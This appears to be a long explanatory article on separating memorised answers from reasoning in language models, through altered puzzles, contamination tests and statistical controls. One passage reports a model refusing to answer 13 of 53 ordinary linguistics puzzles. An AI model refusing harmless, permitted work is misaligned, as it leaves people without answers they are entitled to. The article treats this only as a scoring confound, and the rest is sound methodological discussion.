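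Prompting two of the models to check the premise first raised the share of traps they avoided by 18 to 31 percentage points. But every question in SaliTrap contains an impossible premise, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. A tester would need matching questions with a workable plan, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, to find out whether the prompts made the models better at spotting impossible premises or only more inclined to object.

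The low scores also don't show how often models make such mistakes in daily use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote questions until strong models failed them and kept the ones that most reliably caused failures. Four of the 12 models they tested had been used to select the questions in this way.

### Is the question ambiguous?

Many people blamed the car wash question itself. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* quotes one of them, who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't give the car's location, so the car might already be at the car wash. The user might also want to walk over first to check the queue.

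These readings are possible but strained. Someone who asks whether to drive presumably has a car to drive, and the only car in the question is the dirty one. If that car is already at the car wash, the user could drive only if they had a second one. A model could ask what the user means, but two IBM scientists said that a chatbot that always asked would soon annoy people. One of them, Marina Danilevsky, added that models have since learned the question from the internet, so it no longer works as a test.

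In Jo's first study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still recommended walking in 14 of 20 runs when the instructions stated that the car was in the driveway. An unclear location therefore can't be the main reason for its failures. It may explain some of them, because the model gave six right answers with the location stated and none without it, a difference that luck would not readily produce.

Varying the distance can't show whether a model overlooked the need to bring the car or assumed the car was already at the car wash. A model that made that assumption would treat the trip like a trip for coffee, and its answer would depend on distance in much the same way.

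The human results also lend the objection some support. More than a quarter of the people in the Rapidata survey chose to walk, and fewer should have done so if the question were completely clear and easy. Li and colleagues also seem to have dropped this question from their minimal pairs. Its code in HOB, A1-001, appears among the candidates that failed validation even after a rewrite. They don't give the specific reason, which could have been disagreement about the answer, awkward wording or a fault in the other version of the pair.

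The pairs that passed are a better answer to the objection, because at least four of five raters had to agree on the action in each version. Sixteen of these pairs require an object to be at the destination. On those, the ten models chose the required action 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. In one of these scenarios, someone needs new tyres put on a car and the shop is across the street. The ten models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

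## Separating memory from other causes of failure

A model can fail a variation without having memorised the original. Researchers have found several other causes. The variation may be unclear or harder than the original, its spelling may break into unusual tokens, or the answer may be too long for the space allowed. The model may also refuse to answer, the marker may make a mistake, or the failure may be due to chance.

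### Other reasons for a wrong answer

Apart from reliance on memory, the most obvious reason a model might fail a variation is that it is harder than the original question. Even people did slightly worse on Khouja and colleagues' disguised languages. A variation can also have a second defensible answer, as some of the altered riddles from Fascendini and colleagues did.

Golikov and colleagues' scrambled letters showed how much odd tokens can hurt a model's performance. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) cites a milder case, in which Choudhary and colleagues marked the boundaries between the meaningful parts of words in linguistics puzzles, as one might write "un-help-ful", and models solved more of the puzzles. The grammar hadn't changed, so part of the earlier difficulty probably came from how the words split into tokens.

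Refusals can look like poor reasoning if the tester counts them as errors. In Majmudar and Filatova's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no answer to 13 of 53 unaltered puzzles. It scored about 40% on the puzzles it attempted, but 31% when refusals counted as zero.

Luck can raise a score as well as lower it. A small Llama model got one of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME right through faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right number. On a set of that size, one lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

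The marking can also go wrong. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, used a program to read models' answers to logic puzzles. About a third of the answers it rejected were complete but had an unexpected spelling or layout. With a better program, the share of valid answers rose by 8 to 22 percentage points in most conditions, and by 39 to 83 points for one model. Such errors matter most when the variation changes how models write their answers, because the marking then creates a gap in scores between the original and the variation.

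### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known dispute about such causes began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The researchers had noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which suggested that the older problems were in the training data. To avoid contaminated benchmarks, they used four puzzles that a tester can make larger without changing the rules.

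One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

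Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode was almost always right with 5 disks, but it began to fail at about 8, and its accuracy dropped to nearly zero as more were added. The other reasoning models' accuracy also collapsed at some size in every puzzle. As the models approached that size, they wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Some critics took the study as proof that these models don't reason at all.

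Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was that the longest solutions exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before that point, but argued that they were cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model broke off its answer, saying it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

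River Crossing had a more serious fault. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure, so even a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero. In a third puzzle, Blocks World, Shojaee and colleagues told the models to find a solution with the fewest moves, which can be far harder than finding any valid solution, but their program accepted any valid solution.

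Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. He ran only a few trials, and the result is only weak evidence about whether the models relied on memory. Such programs are standard and probably occur in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out in a later version of their paper, so a model could recite one.

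In the same version, they removed the cases with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because the first wrong move usually came long before any limit. With 8 disks, it came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with 10 disks, within the first 100 or so. Most models already failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

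A steady trickle of small slips doesn't explain the collapse either. Suppose a model gets the 31-move puzzle right 97% of the time. If every move carried the same risk, it would get through 255 moves with a probability of

0.97^(255 ÷ 31) = 0.78,

which is nowhere near a collapse. Claude also once failed within 50 moves with 12 disks, although it got through more than 100 with 10. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire solution for 10, so a model that followed the method reliably should have done equally well on those opening moves.

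Two later studies tested the length objection. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still had difficulty at about 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the puzzle, and they never ran out, so the token limit wasn't the main cause of their failures.

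Results on River Crossing changed greatly when every case had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that held four people, but struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three. The number of people is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. With the larger boat, the player can repeatedly take two pairs over and bring one back, but the smaller boat forces the player to split pairs up.

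This result also weakens a memory-based explanation of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models might do badly at River Crossing because larger versions of it are rare on the web. A version with 100 pairs must be very rare, but Gemini, which wasn't one of the models in their study, solved it.

The critics were right about the impossible puzzles, but models did fail at the Tower of Hanoi well within the token limit, as Shojaee and colleagues said. Those failures are evidence that the models' method was unreliable, but they don't show that the models had memorised the small versions. A model that reasoned its way through 5 disks and lost track at 8 would get the same scores.

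### Step 1: Find out whether the model knows the original

A tester can deal with most of these causes in five steps. The first is to check whether the model has memorised the original question, because if it hasn't, a memorised answer can't explain an error.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with a prompt-completion test. They gave a model the first part of a question, had it continue with the most likely token at each step, and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. One question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B added "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question.

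The table shows how often two models completed a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Problem set | Number of problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The newer sets are an important control because some questions have predictable endings. When given 80% of the text, both models completed about 5% of LiveMathBench. A high rate on MATH-500 would mean little if Qwen did equally well on problems that it couldn't have seen. Its rate on those problems was zero, so memory is by far the best explanation for the 54.6%.

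Wu and colleagues also counted how often the model's continuation contained the right answer when the model had seen only part of the question. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer for 53.6% of questions in MATH-500 and 2.0% in LiveMathBench. For a tester who wants to use variations, this measure is more useful than the completion rate, because a model may have memorised a question without its answer.

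A failed completion is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may have trained on a reworded copy or may know the solution but not the exact wording. A successful completion shows only that the model could have recited the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the completion test on many riddles but still solved most of the altered ones.

### Step 2: Have people check the variation

People who don't know what the test is for should solve the variation and agree on its answer. For a puzzle with fixed rules, such as River Crossing, a program can also check that a solution exists. A task with changed rules also needs a check that the model understands the new rules.

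Even established tests contain wrong answer keys. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, cite error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. If 5% of the keys to the variations are wrong and the originals have been corrected, a model that solves every question correctly will still score 5 points lower on the variations, a drop as large as some that people have attributed to memory.

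Islam and colleagues had experts independently solve a sample of the team's machine-written questions on machine learning and finance, which took about 24 minutes per question. The experts found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none of the finance ones. They also checked questions that at least one of two strong models had got wrong, because faulty answer keys are likely to turn up there.

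Checking only the variations that the model failed is an efficient way to find faulty answer keys, but it can bias a comparison. If a tester discards the bad questions she finds this way, she removes wrong answers but keeps any right answers that the model reached by luck, which raises the score. She should decide which questions to discard before she sees the model's answers.

### Step 3: Ask the same thing in an unfamiliar setting

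The most useful control keeps the logic of the altered puzzle but changes its story and wording so that it no longer resembles the original. Malek and colleagues did this when they replaced the chameleons with football fans.

Imagine that a model gets 90% of a set of well-known puzzles right. It gets 50% of the altered versions right, and 85% of those same altered versions in an unfamiliar setting. The total fall from the originals is 40 points:

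90 − 50 = (90 − 85) + (85 − 50) = 5 + 35.

The second and third sets need exactly the same reasoning, so greater difficulty can't explain the 35-point gap between them, which is associated with familiarity. The other 5 points could come from the altered logic, the unfamiliar wording, or memory having helped on the originals.

The tester can learn more about those 5 points from a fourth set of questions, which keeps the original logic but uses an unfamiliar setting. Suppose the model gets 75% of these right.

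| | Familiar setting | Unfamiliar setting |
|---|---|---|
| Original logic | 90% | 75% |
| Altered logic | 50% | 85% |

The altered logic is now easier, since the model scores 10 points higher on it when neither version looks familiar. Familiarity raises the score by 15 points when the known answer is right and lowers it by 35 when that answer is wrong. Without the fourth set, the tester would have seen only the drop, and might have taken 90% as a fair measure of how well the model solves the original kind of problem.

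Besides prompting a model to recall an answer, familiar wording could lead it to apply the old method, treat the question as a trick or treat the change as a typing error. The tester must also choose both versions before running any model on them, to avoid the selection bias in Malek and colleagues' study.

For everyday questions such as the car wash, no original exists to disguise, so the tester can measure selectivity on minimal pairs instead.

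### Step 4: Repeat the questions and compare them in pairs

One answer per question is little evidence of how often a model would give that answer. Even with several answers, a tester might mistake a chance imbalance for a preference. Hou and Tang calculate that if a model were equally likely to give either of two solutions, the more common one would still make up about 57% of 32 answers on average.

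The comparison should also take account of the pairing between the two versions of each puzzle. If a model gets both versions right, or both wrong, that pair doesn't help show which version is harder for it, so McNemar's test uses only the pairs with different results. If the change had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either version.

In Malek and colleagues' study, o3 solved three more of the 64 altered puzzles in the unfamiliar setting than in the familiar one. Suppose the results differed on only three puzzles, all in favour of the unfamiliar setting. Three tosses of a coin will all land the same way with a probability of

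2 × (½)³ = 0.25.

That probability is the lowest possible, because it would be higher if o3 had also solved some puzzles only in the familiar setting. So the result for o3 alone is quite compatible with chance.

The invented gap of 35 points would be much more convincing. With 100 puzzles, suppose that 40 are right only in the unfamiliar setting and 5 only in the familiar one. The standard error of the difference is then

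√(45 − 35² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 = 0.057,

or 5.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 24 to 46 points.

If the tester asks each question ten times, she should average the ten scores for each version before comparing the versions. For scores of this kind, Majmudar and Filatova use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes account of the size of each difference as well as its direction.

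### Step 5: Count how often the error is the old answer

Familiarity could lower a model's score by 35 points through some general interference, so the last step is to examine the wrong answers. Suppose 38 of the 50 wrong answers in the familiar setting match the answer to the original puzzle, compared with 3 of the 15 in the unfamiliar setting. That leaves 12 other wrong answers in each setting.

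All 35 extra errors then match the old answer, which is strong evidence that the model remembered it. If only 10 of the 50 errors matched the old answer, a half-remembered method or confusion would be a more likely explanation.

The tester needs to count how often the model gives the old answer in the unfamiliar setting because that answer may also be a natural mistake, like leaving Alice out when counting her brother's sisters. If the old answer were just as common in the unfamiliar setting as in the familiar one, giving it would not be evidence of memory.

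A model can also keep giving the same answer without remembering it. Hou and Tang took 48 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic and removed clues until each had two, three or four solutions, including the original one. When a puzzle had four solutions, the models gave their most common answer 65% to 78% of the time, compared with about 35% if they had chosen at random. The most common answer was often the same across different models.

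Hou and Tang tested whether memory of the original puzzles explained the models' answers. They predicted how often each model would give the original solution if it just searched for a solution in a certain order, with the values and clues presented in random order. They compared this prediction with how often each model actually gave the original solution.

| Model | Original solution, compared with the prediction | 95% confidence interval |
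|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.5 points | −4.6 to +5.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | −0.1 points | −6.3 to +6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.6 points | −4.6 to +5.7 |

The models showed no preference for the original solution, although the intervals don't rule out a small one. When two models agreed on a favourite, they chose the original solution in 33% of cases, compared with about 42% expected from random choice.

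The way the models solve puzzles explains their favourite answers better, at least in part. On a simpler set of puzzles, the models tended to behave as if they first filled the position with the fewest options, tried values in the order given, and stopped at the first solution. When the researchers reversed the order of the values, the favourites changed accordingly. When added facts left only one solution, the models almost always found it, even if they had rarely given it before. So a model may rarely give an answer even when it is able to find it.

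The result doesn't rule out a role for memory in logic puzzles generally. Hou and Tang don't know whether their models had been trained on these puzzles. Shuffling the clues may also have made the originals harder to recognise, and the comparison used the program that wrongly rejected many answers.

### Taking the evidence away

A tester can also remove the information that the answer depends on. If the model still answers correctly, it probably got the answer from somewhere else.

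Majmudar and Filatova did this with 53 puzzles from the same linguistics olympiad that Khouja and colleagues used. In a puzzle about Pali, only the third translated example contains the word *hoti* ("is"). Without that example, two of the questions should be impossible to answer.

They deleted one example at a time and never changed one. To find the most important example, they calculated a Question Damage Score:

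D(j) = the number of questions that need a word found only in example j.

In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero. The researchers made one version of each puzzle without its highest-scoring example, and another without an example chosen at random. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to use only the information in the puzzle, and to answer "N/A" if it wasn't enough.

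Across the 106 shortened puzzles, GPT-5.4 never gave up on one it had attempted in full, and Gemini did so twice. Claude did so 21 times, but about as often after a random deletion as after a targeted one. Average scores fell only slightly, which isn't surprising because a deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions.

Majmudar and Filatova put more weight on the individual puzzles. They had Gemini judge whether the original answers still followed from each shortened puzzle. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a shortened version it had judged unsolvable as on the full one, and in seven of those it scored higher. On a Cherokee puzzle, for example, its score rose from 70% to 90%.

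These numbers are weaker evidence of memory than they look. If the deletion affects only a question that the model had already got wrong, the score stays the same even if the model relies entirely on the examples. Memory also doesn't easily explain the seven improvements, since a remembered answer should be available with or without the missing example. Each model tried each version only once, so some of the changes are probably due to luck. Comparing accuracy on only the affected questions before and after the deletion would be a much better test.

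The score can also overstate how hard the words are to recover. It counts every string of letters between two spaces as a separate word, so it can treat a word as lost even when its stem and ending both appear elsewhere in the puzzle and a good solver could combine them.

Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that their test can't separate the possible sources of a right answer. The model may have memorised the published solution, known something about the language, guessed from a related language, or drawn an inference that the score doesn't measure. They suggest testing models on reworded puzzles and newly written ones in extinct languages to distinguish these sources.

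Changing the evidence would often be more informative than removing it. If the example gave *hoti* a different meaning, a model that worked from the puzzle would change its answer, while one that relied on memory would give the old one. After a deletion, the tester can only see whether the answer is right, wrong or "N/A", and a cautious model that remembers the answer may still reply "N/A", as instructed.

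### Looking at the model's probabilities

These tests all rely on what a model writes. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the probabilities used to generate the text, which helped Wu and colleagues study a strange effect of training.

Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, but found that much of the apparent gain only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it already had when prompted without chat formatting.

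The researchers suspected that training with random rewards was bringing out memorised answers. The algorithm limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, in this case to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it both ways about equally. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches the point at which the algorithm would push it back down. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

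On MATH-500, the tokens of right answers typically had high probabilities before this training began. On newly generated ten-step arithmetic problems, their probabilities were typically nearer 0.5, and only correct rewards, not random ones, reliably improved performance.

High probabilities alone don't prove that a model memorised an answer, because a model that is good at a problem will also give the right answer a high probability. The arithmetic problems also had long decimal answers and a reward that gave partial credit, so contamination isn't the only difference between the two sets. The case for memory depends on both these results and the prompt-completion test, in which Qwen reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 questions.

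*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for the mechanism by which such training activates memorised shortcuts. The most convincing evidence of this kind would come from an intervention, such as switching off one part of the network. If the model could then no longer answer the original question but still solved new variations, that part would very probably have been supplying the memorised answer.

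## What failing or passing a variation shows about a model

Suppose a tester has ruled out the other causes, and a model's wrong answers to altered puzzles really do come from its memory of the originals. It's tempting to conclude that the model can't reason. The argument goes like this:

1. A system that reasons isn't swayed by how familiar a problem looks.
2. Language models are swayed by it.
3. Therefore, language models don't reason.

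The second premise held for all nine models that Fascendini and colleagues tested on altered riddles, though to very different degrees. The first premise is weaker because it isn't true of people.

### Three jars of water

In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of problems about measuring water with three jars. In one, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. All the practice problems have this solution, B − A − 2C. Later problems have a shorter solution. The table shows three problems from *Mind the Trap*, a more recent study that used a computer version of the task.

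| | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problem | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Both methods work | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C = 18 |
| The practised method fails | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | A − C = 6 |

Most people who had practised the long method kept using it on problems like the second, while almost everyone who had skipped the practice just added the two jars. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) cites later studies that replicated the effect and found it in other kinds of problem.

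*The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (Ellis and Reingold, 2014) reports that many practised participants say problems like the third have no solution, although newcomers solve them quickly. Anyone who can work out 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 can also work out 14 − 8, so these participants have the necessary skill but don't use it.

Expertise doesn't prevent the effect. Ellis and Reingold describe a study in which chess experts had to find the quickest checkmate in a position that allowed a familiar one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. After finding the familiar checkmate, the experts said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the one they had already found.

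In their experiment, Ellis and Reingold gave 60 students jumbled five-letter words to unscramble. Three of the letters appeared together in the middle of the screen, either as a short word or in scrambled order. The students took 15.3 seconds on average when those letters formed a word and 13.4 seconds when they didn't, but their accuracy hardly differed. A familiar pattern can therefore slow a person down without causing many errors, much as o1 wrote more reasoning for unusual acronyms that it still got right.

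### Believable conclusions

What a problem is about also affects how well people reason. If all students read, and some people who read write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be non-students. Many people think it does follow, but far fewer make the mistake when the conclusion is that some students are professors, although the logic is the same. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable.

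Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind, so that no model could have memorised them, and gave them to people and to several older models, including GPT-3.5. Both people and models did better when the logically correct answer was also the believable one. The arguments that people found hardest tended to be the hardest for the models too.

Even mathematicians make such errors. In one test, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. In one study that Lampinen and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the academic mathematicians and mathematics students got abstract versions of the task right. People do much better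 when the rule to check is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older.

Being swayed by familiar content doesn't show that a system can't reason, because mathematicians are swayed by it too. The first premise is therefore false as it stands. A defender of the argument could weaken it to say that familiarity affects a reasoner less than it affects language models, or in a different way.

### Do people and models make different errors?

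The best-known evidence for a difference between people and models is that people did better on altered riddles than on the originals, while models did worse. But the results for people include only riddles they didn't already know. Comparing them with the models is therefore like comparing the people in Luchins's experiment who skipped the practice with those who did it.

Problem difficulty is a better reason to think that people and models differ. Lampinen and colleagues also tested very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Content didn't significantly affect the accuracy of people or models on these inferences, and earlier research had found that content affects people more when a problem requires a lot of reasoning. Yet models often give the old answer to an altered riddle that requires almost no reasoning. But the participants hadn't learned a famous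 wrong answer about puddles, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

People and models may also react differently when the familiar method fails. Luchins's participants often said the problem had no solution, so they must have noticed that the method gave 9 instead of 6. A model that answers that the cowboy's horse is called Friday, even though he leaves on Monday, shows no sign of detecting a problem. However, the jar problem states the target amount, so the failure is easy to see.

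On the card task, the larger models were more accurate than most of the people and made different errors, though realistic content also helped the models more than it helped the people. So models do seem to differ from people, but not all of the differences suggest that people reason better.

A direct comparison would give some models a series of practice problems, as Luchins did with people, and give others none. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) looked for such an effect in GPT-4o and two Llama models on mathematical problems. Worked examples in the prompt improved accuracy but didn't change the number of steps in the solutions. The paper nevertheless interprets the models' need for more than one step as a sign of a mental set. That doesn't follow, because Luchins's evidence was that practice made people choose a longer method than they otherwise would have.

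### Having an ability and using it

The argument also uses "reason" to mean both having the ability to reason and using that ability on a particular occasion. If a model gives the old answer to an altered puzzle, it didn't reason properly about that puzzle, but it may still have been able to.

Malek and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate the two separately. Let *a* be the probability that a model solves an altered puzzle in an unfamiliar setting, and *r* the probability that a familiar setting leads it to recite the old solution instead. If reciting always gives a wrong answer, then

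accuracy in the familiar setting = *a* × (1 − *r*).

GPT-4o solved 52% of the altered puzzles in the unfamiliar setting and 33% in the familiar one, so *r* = 1 − 0.33 ÷ 0.52, or about 37%. For o3, which scored 80% and 75%, *r* is about 6%. These estimates are probably too high, because the researchers selected puzzles in a way that exaggerated the gap. But they distinguish two weaknesses in GPT-4o. It couldn't solve about half of the puzzles even without a misleading original, and it seems to have failed about a third of the rest because it relied on its memory of the originals. Only the first weakness is evidence that it lacked the ability to solve the puzzles.

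Whether a model's behaviour or its underlying ability matters depends on the purpose of the test. People who rely on a model for advice need to know what it will do, because an ability it doesn't use won't help them. The ability matters when the purpose is to find out whether better prompts or further training could fix the errors.

### Models that memorise and learn at the same time

A model can memorise a set of puzzles and also learn how to solve them. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, by Xie, Huang and colleagues, studies this with puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says, in effect, that they are either both knights or both knaves.

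If Jacob were a knight, his claim would be true and Oliver would be a knight too. But then Oliver would be lying when he says that Jacob is a knave, which a knight can't do. So Jacob is a knave, and Oliver is a knight because he told the truth about him. Changing one statement can reverse the answer. If Jacob instead says that at least one of them is a knave, he can't be a knave himself, because his claim would then be true. So Jacob is the knight and Oliver is the knave.

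The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles with the same number of people. Some training runs included worked solutions and others only the answers. They then made small changes to the training puzzles and calculated a memorisation score:

score = accuracy on the training puzzles × share of the solved puzzles that the model gets wrong after the change.

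A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after the change, scores 0.9 × 50/90 = 0.5. Scores near 0.5 were common on puzzles with eight people. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy was close to zero.

Yet the same training made the models better at new puzzles. Training GPT-4o-mini on only the answers to five-person puzzles raised its accuracy on eight-person puzzles by 26 points. As training went on, the memorisation score rose, but small changes caused errors in a shrinking share of the puzzles the model had solved.

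Invented numbers show how those two trends can occur together. Early in training, a model might solve 20% of the puzzles and get 90% of those wrong after a change, which gives a score of 0.18. Later, it might solve 90% and get 60% of those wrong, which gives 0.54. The score triples because the model solves far more of the original puzzles, even though it also handles changes better.

The score doesn't measure memory alone, because a model with an unreliable method could also solve a puzzle and then fail a close variation. Scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones, which is better evidence that memory played a part. The improvement on new puzzles could come from a narrow solution pattern that works only for knights and knaves, but it couldn't come from a stored list of answers to five-person puzzles. So a model that has memorised some puzzles may still have a method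 for solving them.

### Published variations lose their value

Passing a variation is weaker evidence once the variation is public, because later models may have trained on it.

The earlier example of the solver and the reciter shows how quickly the evidence weakens. The solver got a new variation right 90% of the time and the reciter 10%. If a reciter that has memorised the variation also gets it right 90% of the time, a correct answer doesn't help distinguish it from the solver.

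| Chance that the reciter has memorised the variation | A right answer multiplies the odds of a solver by | A wrong answer divides them by |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 9 |
| 25% | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 3 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

As a variation is discussed publicly, a right answer loses value as evidence much faster than a wrong one. After two years of discussion, a model may pass only because it has seen the answer, but a failure is still informative because the model had every opportunity to memorise it.

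There is little direct evidence that newer models have learned particular viral questions. One of the IBM scientists said they had learned the car wash question, but an improvement on that question alone could also come from better reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues came closest to testing this when they found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved their published problem about Alice but did badly on a very similar unpublished one. A tester could run the same comparison for any viral question by writing several new ones with the same structure. If a model does much better on the viral question than on the new ones, it has probably learned the viral one.

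### Problems that nobody has solved

A tester can rule out a memorised answer by using problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

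In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026), five models had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets. All its attempts together cost over $220,000.

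One of those three is among Erdős's oldest problems, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for every fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

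Astra can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom also judged that its six solutions to one problem used three distinct arguments, and that its four solutions to another used three. These results refute, at least for Astra, the claim that language models can only return stored answers.

The test works only if the problems are unsolved. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's vice president of science at the time claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published. The problems Bloom selected are less likely to have overlooked solutions, because mathematicians have studied most of them intensively. Someone also has to confirm that each statement in Lean matches the original problem, and Bloom chose or reviewed the statements himself.

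Solving an open problem doesn't show how original the solution is. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such solutions often combine existing ideas, and even a famous problem may be solved with a small change to a known method. So a model could have remembered every technique it used. But many human proofs also rely on remembered techniques, and choosing and combining techniques to solve a new problem is a large part of what people mean by mathematical reasoning.

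Open problems also become less useful over time. According to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, partly through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. None of the models Epoch had evaluated had training data recent enough to include any of those solutions. For later models, Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before the model's training data ended.

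None of this shows that Astra would answer an altered riddle correctly. An open problem has no well-known answer to mislead the model. Astra also worked on each of its two official solutions for about 15 hours and could check its proofs in Lean, so it had many chances to find mistakes. A chatbot usually answers an everyday question once, within seconds or minutes, and gets no sign if the answer is wrong. The studies of altered riddles and puzzles used earlier models, so a new test would be needed to find out whether Astra also avoids familiar but wrong answers to easy questions.

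### Two readings of the evidence

Researchers still disagree about what models do when they appear to reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) includes interviews with several of them.

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model has absorbed a vast number of examples of written reasoning and pieces together text that resembles them. Mathematics and programming suit this approach because a program can check the results during training and reward the right ones. The written reasoning works a little like mumbling to jog one's memory, so its words matter less than whether they bring up something useful.

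In 2025, Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse. Another study found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in several open models had very little effect on the answer. A tester therefore can't rely on written reasoning to show how a model reached its answer. If the reasoning contains steps from the original puzzle, that is still evidence of memory, but a model could also recall an answer and write a plausible derivation for it.

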